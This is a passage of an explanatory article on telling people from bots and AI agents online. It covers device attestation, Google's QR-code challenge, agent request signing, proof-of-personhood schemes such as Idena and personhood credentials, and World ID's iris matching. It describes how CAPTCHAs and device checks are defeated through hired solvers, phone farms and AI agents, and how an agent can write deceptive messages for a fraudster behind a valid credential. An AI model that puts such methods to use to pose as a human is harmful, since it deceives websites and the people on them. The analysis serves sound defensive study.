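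A person can easily get past the test by giving the web address to an agent, letting it pass and then telling it what to do on the site. The researchers argue that a person who helps to answer will be too slow, and that if the model does everything, an agent really has passed. They accept that the test can't exclude a person whose tools meet all its requirements. This is the hired-solver problem in reverse, because a real agent passes the test for a person, who could then publish posts on Moltbook that no agent wrote.

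## Device checks and agents that identify themselves

Ousat and colleagues recommended making trust harder to transfer, and one way to do this is to tie it to a particular device. An attacker can copy a browser's cookies, but a modern phone keeps a secret key inside a protected chip that should never release it. The chip can use this key to sign a statement that the phone is genuine and runs approved software, and a server can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This process is called device attestation. It works however good programs become at puzzles, because the visitor has no puzzle to solve.

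Device checks create a privacy problem. If a phone signed every statement with the same key, websites could use that key to identify the phone and track it across the web.

### How a device vouches for a visitor without naming them

A method called Privacy Pass avoids this. It dates from 2018 and was meant to reduce the number of Cloudflare CAPTCHAs shown to users of Tor, a network that hides where visits come from (Mozilla, 2026). A person solved one CAPTCHA, received several tokens and used them later instead of solving more. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, then turned the idea into a general design. Its *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023) divides the work among a client (the visitor's device), an origin (the website), an attester that checks the client, and an issuer that supplies the tokens.

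Apple built its version, Private Access Tokens, into iPhones and Macs in 2022. The exchange runs as follows, based on Apple's description in Packet Storm's *Apple's iOS 16 will give you an alternative to irritating CAPTCHA tests*:

1. The website sends the device a challenge that names an issuer the website trusts.
2. The device prepares a token request and "blinds" it, which means disguising it so that nobody can link it to the challenge.
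3. The device sends the blinded request to Apple's attester. The attester checks the certificates in the device's protected chip, confirms that the owner's Apple account is in good standing, and limits how many requests each device can make.
4. If all is well, the issuer signs the blinded request without seeing what is underneath.
5. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token, and sends the token to the website.
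6. The website checks the signature with the issuer's public key and lets the visitor through.

Blind signing is like signing a form through an envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature presses through onto the form, and the owner then takes the form out. The signer signs without seeing the form but can later confirm that the signature is real.

RSA, a widely used signature scheme, can illustrate this with small numbers. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a public number. Suppose the public number is 33, the secret power is 7 and the token is 5. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to a public power, here 3, and again keeping the remainder, which should equal the token.

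- The device picks a random number, 2, and raises it to the public power to get 8. It multiplies the token by 8 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
- The issuer sees only the 7. It raises 7 to its secret power, which leaves 28.
- The device divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, exactly the signature the issuer would have put on 5.
- The website raises 14 to the power 3, gets a remainder of 5 and accepts the token.

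The issuer can't work out that the token was 5, because a token of 10 and a random number of 16 would also have produced the 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

The website therefore learns that some approved device asked for the token, but not which one. It still sees the visitor's network address and cookies, so the token doesn't make the visitor anonymous. Mozilla warns that Apple's version depends on the attester and the issuer not colluding, since together they could track users.

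For Private Access Tokens, Apple checks that the hardware is genuine, that the account is in good standing and, optionally, that the device is not making requests too often, according to the blog Educated Guesswork. None of these checks tests whether a human is using the device, although Cloudflare's *Private Access Tokens* presents the tokens as a replacement for older ways of determining this.

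### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023, Google proposed a device check for browsers called Web Environment Integrity. In *Intent to Prototype*, posted on 8 May, Wiser (2023) told developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that his team planned to build it. A website would request a token from the browser, and an attester, usually part of the operating system, would certify the device and its software. Wiser hoped this would replace browser fingerprinting, which also helps companies track people.

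Many of the replies were hostile. Critics worried that someone who had modified their own phone might fail the check, and that a website could then refuse to serve them. Wiser said he shared this concern and suggested a "holdback", in which the browser would withhold the token on some visits even when the device qualified. With a 10% holdback, a website that turned away everyone without a token would also turn away 10% of visits from qualifying devices, which would discourage it from doing so. But a fraudster could send no token and hide among the held-back visitors. Anti-fraud companies had already told Google that holdbacks would make the scheme less useful to them.

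Rick Byers, a Chromium developer, pointed out that someone could connect a bot-controlled screen, keyboard and mouse to a fully attested device. He also asked how anyone could launch a new browser if websites accepted only approved ones. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged Google to retract the proposal. He said fraudsters could use Mechanical Turk to cheaply hire people with legitimate devices. The digital-rights group EFF warned in *WEI?* that some websites would probably block everyone without an approved operating system and browser.

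By September, Google had accepted that the holdback was not enough, because neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain it. Minutes from W3C (2023) list "No DRM for the web" among the lessons, comparing the proposal to the digital locks on films and music. Google (2023) announced on 2 November that the Chrome team had dropped the proposal. Google planned instead a much narrower check for streaming video and audio inside Android apps.

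### Scanning a code with an approved phone

Google returned to device checks for the web in a different form. On 22 April 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a platform that includes reCAPTCHA and assesses people, bots and AI agents. If a visit looks fraudulent, the website can show a QR code for the visitor to scan with a phone. Google says this challenge is meant "to prove human presence" and to make automated fraud unprofitable.

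According to Google's developer documentation, the user scans the code, and the phone runs a check in its trusted execution environment, a part of the processor sealed off from ordinary apps. An Android user then presses "Confirm verification" and "Done", while an iPhone user presses only "Done". If the user is already browsing on the phone, a button replaces the code. Google says it uses a second device because automation and click farms (businesses that pay people to click) can sometimes get past picture and audio challenges.

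An Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play services, Google's proprietary background software. An iPhone needs iOS 16 according to the developer documentation, or iOS 15 according to the help page. Older versions require a separate reCAPTCHA app. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived copy of the help page from October 2025 with a similar Android requirement, so Google had been preparing the check for at least six months before the announcement.

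People without an approved phone can take an ordinary challenge instead. On its help page, Google calls the phone check experimental and tells users who can't complete it to click "Visual" or "Audio". According to Google's *Configure challenge policies*, a website has to ask Google to put it on a list before it can use the check, and picture puzzles remain the default.

These alternatives matter to many people, including those who have no smartphone and those who use GrapheneOS or another version of Android without Google's software. IT-Administrator's *reCAPTCHA per QR-Code und Google-Pflicht* adds owners of Huawei phones without Google services, and reports that phones without Play services make up a considerable share in parts of Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. The storage company MEGA has warned that Google may eventually remove the alternatives.

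Google has a reason to remove the alternatives, because a program can click "Visual" too, and AI agents can already solve the picture puzzles. But doing so would lock out everyone who lacks the right phone.

### Is this the 2023 proposal again?

Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, argues that Google has relaunched the rejected proposal as a product, this time without a public review. Kushnir writes for Private Captcha, which sells a rival service, and gets some of the history wrong. Google withdrew the 2023 proposal after about six months, not three weeks, and launched Fraud Defense in April, not May. But CyberInsider reports that the developers of GrapheneOS, who don't sell CAPTCHAs, make much the same criticism. They also have an interest, since their users fail the check.

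As critics say, both schemes make access depend on hardware and software that a large company has approved. GrapheneOS also complains that Play Integrity, Google's service for checking Android devices, rejects its security-focused system but accepts old certified phones that no longer get security updates. If so, passing the check shows that Google has approved a phone, not that the phone is secure.

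The 2023 proposal, however, would have checked the browser and device that loaded the page, while the QR challenge checks a separate phone. Someone with an unusual browser on a Linux computer can therefore pass by scanning the code with an ordinary Android phone. Google also presents the QR challenge as a response to suspicious visits and still offers other challenges. The charge would be much stronger if Google removed those alternatives.

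Kushnir also argues that every successful scan tells Google which device visited which website. Google's instructions don't mention a blinding step like Apple's, though this doesn't show that Google keeps a record of these visits. IT-Administrator warns that people who get used to scanning codes to enter websites will find it hard to recognise a criminal's fake code.

### What a phone proves and what it costs to fake

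A device check can confirm that a phone is genuine, which is evidence that somebody paid for it. The check doesn't show that a person is holding the phone, since a camera can read a QR code and a simple machine can press a button. It also doesn't show that the owner has only one phone, so someone with 200 genuine phones will pass the check with each of them.

The defence therefore depends on cost, as Google's own phrase about unprofitable fraud suggests. Kushnir estimates that a suitable Android phone costs a bot farm about $30. That is a lot more than a tenth of a cent for a solved CAPTCHA, but the farm can use the phone again:

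> cost per pass = price of phone ÷ (passes per day × days before Google blocks it).

For 100,000 passes with $30 phones, and ignoring labour, electricity and resale value, this gives:

| Passes allowed per phone per day | Phone works for a year | Google blocks it after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,200 | $429,000 |
| 20 | $410 | $21,400 |
| 1,000 | $8 | $430 |

Solving services charge between $10 and $500 for 100,000 ordinary CAPTCHAs. Defeating the phone check could cost far more than that or no more, depending on how strictly Google limits the number of checks per phone and how soon it notices abuse. Google's instructions don't give a limit. A fairly strict one would rarely affect honest users, because few people need to pass 20 checks in a day.

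Such a limit would also restrict hired workers, which a puzzle can't do. A solving service could send a picture of the QR code to a worker, who would scan it with their own phone, unless Google can detect that the two devices are far apart. But a worker who handles 360 challenges an hour would use up a daily allowance of 20 in just over three minutes, so the service would need more phones, however little it paid its workers.

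Google is also testing a challenge that looks for a person more directly. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* that the visitor waves or makes another gesture at a webcam. According to Google's *Hand gesture verification*, the software extracts the coordinates of 21 points on the hand, and Google deletes the video afterwards. Unlike an attested phone, a moving hand is some evidence that a person is present. But the video passes through the visitor's own computer, where an attacker might be able to substitute a recording or a generated hand.

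### When the customer sends an agent

Even a perfect test for humans would now block some visitors that many websites want and admit others that they don't. If a woman asks an AI agent to buy her a pair of shoes, the test would turn the agent away, even though the shop would like the sale. It would also admit a person who signs in with a stolen password.

Bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare figures cited in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The technology company Thales puts bots' share of traffic at 53%, but says they overtook people in 2023. The security company HUMAN reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold.

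The three companies behind these figures each see only part of the web, and all of them sell protection against bots. Their figures also count requests rather than visitors. If one search-engine crawler loads 1,000 pages and 50 people load 10 each, the crawler accounts for two-thirds of the requests. HUMAN's growth rate doesn't show how large agent traffic is, and crawlers collecting training data still account for 67.5% of the AI traffic HUMAN measures. Detectors miss some agents and wrongly flag some people as bots. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which such false flags led to "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%. The figures show that bots send a great many requests, but not how many visitors are agents shopping for someone.

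Fraud Defense lets websites set separate rules for agents. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* gives the example of a shop that lets a verified agent look up products and prices but applies stricter rules when the agent opens a customer's account or pays. One of Google's sample rules exempts an agent called "google-agent" from challenges. Each website chooses its own rules, but Google has a conflict of interest because it both runs agents and supplies the system for admitting them.

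Mozilla argues that a website only needs to know that each visitor is within a limit on activity, not whether the visitor is human, because bots do harm by acting on a scale people can't match. The limit has to be tied to something an attacker can't cheaply acquire in bulk. An approved phone would work, but so would a paid subscription, a phone number or an old account.

In May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others began to sketch a system like this, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). A company that provides a VPN, for example, could give each subscriber a few anonymous tokens. A website would exchange a token for a credential with a hidden counter, which the website could raise after good behaviour and lower after bad. The credential would show the website only whether the visitor was still within its limit. An agent could use its user's credential, and the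 agent's behaviour would count against the same limit.

Because a website can't see which company vouched for a newcomer, it has to give all newcomers the level of access that suits the least reliable company on its list. People nobody vouches for would still face CAPTCHAs or have to create an account. Mozilla has reason to want such a system, since the privacy protections in its Firefox browser can make users look like bots. It says that many details of PACT still have to be worked out, including a rigorous security analysis.

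### Agents that sign their requests

An agent can also say openly that it is an agent. At present it might do so in the description that browsers send to websites, but any program can copy that text. Web Bot Auth replaces the description with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address.
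2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the website and the address of the public key, and has an expiry time.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.
4. The website then decides what to do with requests from that operator's address. It might allow them, limit them or block them.

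A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the message. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google say it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can start again with a new address. Someone who intercepts a signature may also be able to reuse it until it expires, and the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

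The scheme is still some way from being a standard. The IETF set up a working group in October 2025, and IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* gives April 2026 as the target for submitting the signing method for approval. That month, IETF's *webbotauth usecases* (2026) still reported disagreement about the group's scope. The group adopted Meunier and Major's text as its working draft on 1 September. Google says that Fraud Defense is already integrating with Web Bot Auth, and @IT reports that Browserbase is working with Cloudflare to spread its use.

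Signing lets an honest agent build a reputation that an impostor can't borrow, but a dishonest agent can leave its requests unsigned and pose as a person using Chrome. Meunier and Major write that a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, since most requests don't have one. The working group's charter leaves out methods for telling unsigned bots from people. A website that blocked every unsigned request would turn away almost all its human visitors, so it still needs another way to decide which unsigned requests to accept.

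## Personhood credentials and proof of personhood

A website that cannot tell which unsigned requests come from people can instead limit how much each person gets. If every account required its own credential, and nobody could get more than one, an attacker who wanted 100,000 accounts would need credentials from 100,000 people.

*Proof of personhood* is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. A CAPTCHA cannot show this, because a hired worker who solves 360 in an hour can pass as 360 different people.

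### The Sybil attack

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) named the trick of posing as many parties by holding many identities. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store one another's files without a central server. Such a network might put copies of a file on three computers in case one fails or cheats. But the network can tell computers apart only by the identities they present, so if one computer presents all three, the extra copies give no protection.

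Douceur proved that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Two strangers can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard calculations in the time that one takes. This test has two weaknesses:

- An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ρ members. If the test is light enough for an old laptop, someone with a machine 50 times as fast can be 50 people.
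- Everyone has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can pass once, free up the machine and pass again under another name.

Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If any three members can admit a newcomer by vouching, an attacker who controls three identities can create as many more as he likes.

Douceur also noticed that many systems implicitly depend on an authority, such as the body that allocates network addresses. Device attestation depends on the phone's maker in the same way.

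His results concern computers, whose power varies enormously. People are more alike, because everyone has one body and can be in only one place at a time.

### Pseudonym parties and webs of trust

The most literal use of this fact is the pseudonym party, which Ford, a computer scientist, was writing about by 2006. Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017), in *Proof-of-Personhood*, worked out how to run one:

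1. The organisers announce a time and place. Each person who plans to attend creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. The doors close at a fixed time. After that, people may leave but nobody may enter.
3. The attendees file past the organisers, who record each public key and mark each person with an ink stamp. The attendees then go into a second room and cannot come back.
4. Observers film the event. Attendees may cover their faces, since nobody needs to know who they are.
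5. The organisers publish the list of public keys. Anyone whose secret matches a key on the list holds one token, which is valid until a set date.

Attendees need to trust only that at least one organiser and one of the organisers' servers are honest. The scheme's weakness is the inconvenience of turning up in person, and doing so again when the tokens expire. Parties in different towns have to happen at nearly the same time, because otherwise one person could attend two and collect two tokens. Borge and colleagues suggested starting with small local currencies and a party every few months. C4DT's *Proof-of-Personhood*, a project page from a research centre at the same university, now lists the work as inactive.

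BrightID avoids the gathering by using a social graph, a map of who has vouched for whom. An attacker's fake accounts can vouch for each other freely but will have few links to real people, so a cluster with few links to the rest of the graph looks suspicious. BrightID ran for years without identity documents, body scans or a central operator. *Who Watches the Watchmen*, a 2020 review, explains the appeal of such systems by pointing out that most digital identity schemes borrow their legitimacy from institutions such as national ID offices, which leaves open the question "Who verifies the verifier?"

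Vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that they have only one account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person who moves in several separate social circles may get a credential from each. Someone with few friends online may not get one at all.

### Idena's hidden operators

Idena, a blockchain project that started in August 2019, moved the gathering online. Every one to three weeks, all its participants logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles called flips. Each flip showed the same pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story. Participants made the flips themselves, and an answer counted as right if about two-thirds of them agreed on it. Few people could solve two sets in the time allowed, which made it hard to keep more than one account.

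Idena paid participants in its own currency and gave them votes. It also made accounts hard to sell by locking away a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw this money, and withdrawing it closed the account, so a buyer risked losing both if the seller had kept a copy of the key.

*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that no bot succeeded in creating fake accounts on Idena up to May 2022, but that people caused problems. Groups of accounts began sending their earnings to a single address simultaneously, which suggested that one operator held all their keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about finding more than 500 people who would solve the puzzles for pay or recruit others to do so. Some participants used altered software that hid their own keys from them.

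The arrangement was profitable. A session took about 15 minutes, including preparation, and earned a median of $14. In Indonesia, where one operator ran more than 1,400 paid accounts, the median wage was about 72 cents an hour. An operator there could have paid $1 per session, more than five times the local rate, and kept $13.

In March 2021 Idena tried to make these pools visible by letting accounts join one officially. Each pool got a single vote, however many accounts it had. But pools also became cheaper to run, because an operator needed only one computer on the network instead of one per account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%. They ended up with 2.4% of the votes but 70% of the rewards.

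Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 Idena pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. In every pool, they found signs that an outsider held the keys. After grouping pools that sent money to each other, they counted 23 operators. In May 2022, these operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards, and the three largest controlled 19% of the accounts.

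The evidence of central control is strong. Part of it comes from insiders who had reason to play it down, because Nikulin founded Idena and both he and Berman hold its currency. What the participants understood is less certain. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer from the lack of public complaints that most did not know what they had given up, but some may have handed over their keys to save themselves trouble. Either way, Idena had shown that nearly every account had a different person behind it, but not that those people controlled their accounts.

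Idena also depends on flips being hard for programs to solve, and AI agents now threaten that. A program that could solve flips could attend thousands of sessions at once, while a person can attend only one. In August 2022, Idena started adding noise to the pictures to hinder image recognition, although distortion had already failed to protect text CAPTCHAs.

### The 2024 proposal

Adler and colleagues, a group of 32 from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and elsewhere, set out a more general design. A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a person without showing which person. An issuer, such as a government or a charity, checks that someone is a person and grants them the credential. The holder keeps it on a device, and services such as social networks ask for proof of it.

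The system has to meet two requirements:

- **Credential limit.** An issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks for an existing one at enrolment, and it either sets an expiry date or makes holders prove themselves again from time to time.
- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** Each service knows the holder by a pseudonym that is useless anywhere else. The service learns only that a valid credential exists and, if the holder agrees, whether anyone has used it there before. Issuers and services cannot trace the holder from one service to another, even if they pool their records.

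These requirements can coexist. A government could issue one credential for each tax number and record which numbers it had already used, but not which credential it issued for each.

Adler and colleagues say AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the design relies on both limits. The offline check can be indirect, as with a passport whose holder once had to appear at an office. The cryptography is safe only until a person or a program finds a weakness in it, so an issuer needs a way to replace it quickly.

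Adler and colleagues expect CAPTCHAs and behavioural checks to fall short because these tests rely on a shrinking difference between people and programs. Once a website cannot tell the two apart, it cannot restrict programs without also restricting people. The researchers also cite hired solvers and the falling cost of AI as reasons.

Detecting AI-generated content has different limitations. Attackers can alter a text or picture to hide its origin, and anyone who runs an open model can remove the code that marks its output. More fundamentally, deception doesn't require AI-generated content. A network of automated accounts can push a political cause by reposting only what real people wrote, so a detector would find nothing to flag. A detector can also correctly flag content as AI-generated when the person behind it is not deceiving anyone. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who speaks through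 an AI copy of his voice after an illness and finds that companies block his calls as likely scams.

They also reject having a single issuer for everyone, because it would have too much power. If a service accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can open three accounts, so an attacker who wants 100,000 accounts needs about 33,000 people instead of 100,000. They think having a choice of issuers is worth the weaker limit.

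### How one secret gives two codes

The pseudonyms come from a calculation that is easy to do but, with large enough numbers, very hard to reverse. Suppose Ana wants to join a forum and a marketplace. In this small example, every result is the remainder after dividing by 23.

Ana's phone picks a secret number, 7. Her public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ (128) is divided by 23. The issuer confirms that she has no credential yet and adds 13 to its public list of valid keys without ever seeing the 7.

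Each service has a number of its own, which the system derives from the service's web address. The forum's is 9 and the marketplace's is 18. Ana raises each to the power of her secret:

> code for the forum: 9⁷ leaves 4
>
> code for the marketplace: 18⁷ leaves 6

She now has to convince the forum that the secret behind the 4 also matches a key on the issuer's list. If she simply sent the 7, the forum could pose as her everywhere. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a single key, it can work like this:

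1. Ana picks a random number, 3. She sends the forum 2³, which is 8, and 9³, which leaves 16.
2. The forum replies with a random challenge, 2.
3. Ana multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random number, which gives 2 × 7 + 3 = 17. Powers repeat every eleven steps in this example, so 17 works the same as 6, and she sends 6.
4. The forum checks that 2⁶ matches 8 × 13², which both leave 18, and that 9⁶ matches 16 × 4², which both leave 3.

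Someone without the secret could prepare numbers that fit one challenge but would fail the other ten. Real systems have so many possible challenges that a lucky guess is practically impossible. The 6 doesn't reveal the secret, because Ana's random number hides it.

This version would still reveal that key 13 is hers. To hide that, she goes through the exchange for every key on the list at once. She can fake the answer for any key whose challenge she chooses, but the challenges must add up to the number the forum sent, so there is always one she can't choose. She answers that one with her secret, and the forum can't tell which it was. Borge and colleagues use a related technique, the linkable ring signature, and newer kinds of proof stay short even when the list is long.

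If Ana tries to open a second account at the forum, she has to use the same secret, because she has no other that matches a listed key. The calculation gives 4 again, which the forum finds in its records. The forum can then refuse her or, if it allows three accounts per person, count how many she has. If it has suspended her, it can keep her out.

The forum and the marketplace can't match Ana by her codes, because one has a 4 and the other a 6. They would need to discover that the same power turns 9 into 4 and 18 into 6. With numbers this small they could try every power, but no known method would do it in a reasonable time with numbers as large as those in real systems. The issuer can't help them, since it has her public key but not her secret. The codes protect only the credential, so the sites can still match Ana if she gives both the same email address.

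### Passports and government wallets

Some projects build on documents that people already have. The chip in a modern passport holds data that the government has digitally signed, and a phone can read this data at close range. The zkPassport project uses it to create a zero-knowledge proof from a passport or national identity card. *zk-X509* (2026) describes a similar system for X.509 certificates, a common format for digital certificates. That system needs no chip reader and also checks whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate. The limit per person depends on the underlying document, so someone with two passports might get two credentials.

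The Canadian province of British Columbia already issues something close to a personhood credential, according to Adler and colleagues, and the European Union is developing digital identity wallets. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites two recent steps toward such systems. In May 2025 the European Commission issued rules for registering services that request data from a wallet. In November 2025 the IETF published a standard for selective disclosure, which lets a holder reveal some fields of a signed document, such as an age, and withhold the rest.

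Selective disclosure alone does not meet the second requirement. If Ana shows two services the same signed document, they can match the signature even if neither sees her name. To prevent this, a wallet has to use a fresh copy with a different signature each time, or a zero-knowledge proof.

### Sale, rental and theft

Cryptography can't stop Ana from letting someone else use her secret. If services set no limit on accounts per credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify one account after another and hand them to bots. A limit of one account per credential makes this more expensive. An attacker can buy 100,000 CAPTCHA solutions for about $100, and they may all come from a few workers. With credentials, the attacker needs 100,000 different people, who would cost $500,000 at $5 each.

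*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging a proof-of-personhood system by what an attacker pays for each credential after the first. Ideally, the first would be free and no amount of money would buy another.

Adler and colleagues argue that people will be reluctant to sell their only credential, which is plausible for an outright sale but less so for rental. Ana could rent out her place on a dating site she never intends to join and lose nothing she cares about. Regular re-authentication doesn't prevent this, because she can prove herself again whenever the renter asks, as Idena's participants did. Idena overstates the risk in one respect, since it paid people just for holding an account and most websites don't. But the holder of a credential that hundreds of services accept could rent out a place on each of them.

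Theft is easier to limit, because the victim wants to help. A short expiry period limits how long a stolen credential works, and the issuer can cancel the credential on request. The issuer must first identify the victim's credential, which is harder if it has kept no record. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or a separate hardware key. Expiry also creates a problem for services. If renewal gives Ana a new secret, her code at the forum changes and her suspension lapses, so bans are temporary unless the system carries the old secret forward.

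### Exclusion and the power of issuers

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to World Bank figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. The proposed remedy is for several issuers to accept different kinds of evidence, and for services to accept the credentials their users can obtain. Nearly everyone could qualify through a body scan, which is part of the case for World ID, but many civil liberties groups object to such scans. More ways to qualify would also let a determined attacker collect more credentials, so a service can't have both the widest access and the strictest limit per person.

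An issuer can abuse its position even if it can't see where people use their credentials. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and any issuer could secretly create them for people who don't exist. Fake credentials are especially hard to detect because the privacy protections that hide a real person's key among the others would hide the fake ones too. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, published code and competing issuers. Auditors could compare the number of credentials with the number of enrolments, but only if the issuer gives them access.

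Services also gain power. Someone unfairly banned from a forum can currently open another account. A well-enforced limit on accounts per person would prevent this, just as it would prevent banned spammers from returning.

### Pressure to ask everyone

Websites may come to demand credentials where they aren't needed. Adler and colleagues recommend keeping credentials optional and using them for extra features instead of basic access. But they also describe how an optional check can become hard to refuse. If trustworthy users have good reason to verify their AI agents, others will start to suspect unverified agents. The same reasoning applies to people, and they acknowledge that readers might dismiss what unverified people write as disinformation. Someone who declines a credential to protect their privacy would then look like a bot, as people who block tracking already do to risk-scoring systems.

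The main reply is that without credentials, websites overwhelmed by fake accounts may ask for a passport photo, which reveals far more. This argument is good only where a credential replaces an identity check, not an anonymous sign-up. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents proof of humanity as a balance between privacy, free speech and authenticity. The law can limit identity checks. India's Supreme Court, for example, ruled that banks may not require customers to provide details from Aadhaar, the national identity system, to open an account.

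### An AI behind a valid credential

A person with a valid credential can open an account and hand it to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues accept this and say the credential limits the scale of the deception. A fraudster with one verified dating profile can let an agent write every message, but can't run a thousand profiles at once, and loses their only profile if the site finds out.

How much a personhood credential helps depends on what the service limits. An agent can write to far more people in a day than its owner could, so the service also has to cap the number of messages per account. Even then, if honest members all let agents write for them, people will write very little of the conversation, even though every account belongs to a real person.

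Adler and colleagues see a use for this kind of delegation when it is disclosed. An agent on a marketplace could prove that it acts for a real person, and the marketplace could suspend that person's credential if the agent cheated. The buyer would still not know whom to sue, because the credential hides the owner's name. A dating site that wants its members to write their own messages would have to look for other signs of automation, such as an account active at every hour of the day.

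## World ID and its iris scans

World ID is the largest attempt to put proof of personhood into use. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded in 2019, launched the project in 2023 as Worldcoin and renamed it World in October 2024. World ID tries to limit each person to one credential by scanning their irises, the coloured rings around the pupils, with a football-sized device called the Orb.

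### From an eye to a credential

Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, describe the system that compares the scans. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, which reproduces older text from World's white paper, explains how software encodes an iris. Together they give this procedure:

1. The Orb photographs both eyes and checks that a living person is in front of it.
2. Its software turns each iris into a code of 12,800 bits. Filters pick out fine patterns of various sizes and angles, and the code records where the patterns lie, not how strong they are, so blur or a change of lighting alters few bits. A second string of bits, the mask, marks places that an eyelid or eyelash covered.
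3. The Orb splits each code into shares for three separate parties.
4. The three parties jointly compare the newcomer's codes with every code already enrolled. The result is a single yes or no.
5. If there is no match, the parties add the new shares to their database, and the newcomer gets a World ID on their phone.

Two codes match if few enough of their visible bits differ. For example, the short codes 10110100 and 10010110 differ in the third and seventh places. If an eyelash covers the seventh, one of the seven visible bits differs, or 14%. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits. Because people tilt their heads, the system tries each new code in 31 slightly rotated positions.

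### What World keeps

Tools for Humanity says the Orb holds the data only in temporary memory and deletes it all after the scan. An encrypted copy goes to the user's phone, and fragments of the codes stay with the parties that compare them.

World keeps a database of everyone enrolled, because otherwise it could not recognise someone who came back for a second credential. No single party can read the database, so several news reports that say World has no central database are only half right. The earlier arrangement was less private. According to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, Tools for Humanity compared the iris codes on a server it ran itself.

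To split the number 1 into three shares, for example, a computer could pick 47 and 85 at random and choose 69 as the third, because the three add up to 201, which leaves 1 after division by 100. Each share alone looks random. The parties can add shared numbers without revealing them, and can multiply them if they also exchange some randomised data. Together, these operations are enough to count differing bits.

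The protection fails if two of the three parties collude, since together they could recover the codes. Bloemen and colleagues therefore assume that most of the parties are honest. They also assume that all three follow the procedure, although they say the design can be adapted to cope with a party that cheats.

*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026), an outside analysis, identifies another gap in what World has published. A correct finding that a person is new can go out of date before the system acts on it. If one person has two enrolments open at once, and the system checks both before adding either to the database, it will correctly find no match for either and issue two credentials. The documents the researchers examined did not establish that World prevents this, but the researchers did not test the working system. Having two enrolments open at once would also be hard for someone who has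 to stand in front of an Orb.

Wang and colleagues also describe a draft design for checking that a returning user is the person who enrolled. It would send images to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a remote server. The draft is separate from World's existing face check, which runs on the phone. If World adopted the draft, the privacy of those images would depend on the enclave. Bloemen and colleagues note that attacks regularly break the security of such hardware.

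### Why a newcomer is harder to check than a returning user

A phone that recognises its owner's face makes one comparison. World has to compare each newcomer with everyone enrolled, and every comparison is another chance of a false match, which would wrongly refuse a new person as a duplicate. If p is the chance of a false match between two people, and N people are enrolled, then

> chance of wrongful refusal = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about N × p when this is small.

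Suppose p is one in a trillion. With ten million people enrolled, a newcomer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongful refusal. The total number of people refused grows faster still, because more people are applying and each faces a larger database:

| People enrolled | Newcomer's chance of wrongful refusal | People wrongly refused so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 50 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
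| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 |

Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, compares the chance of a false match somewhere in a database to the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. With a false-match rate of one in a trillion, a false match becomes more likely than not when the database reaches 1.2 million people. With face recognition that has a false-match rate of one in 1,000, this happens at 38 people.

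World can reach very low rates because people have two eyes. Its white paper gives a deliberately cautious early estimate for a single eye: a false match once in a million comparisons, and a failure to recognise the same eye 0.5% of the time. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the choice of rule makes an enormous difference:

| The system reports a duplicate if | Two different people match | A returning person goes unnoticed |
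|---|---|---|
| either eye matches | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| both eyes match | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 |

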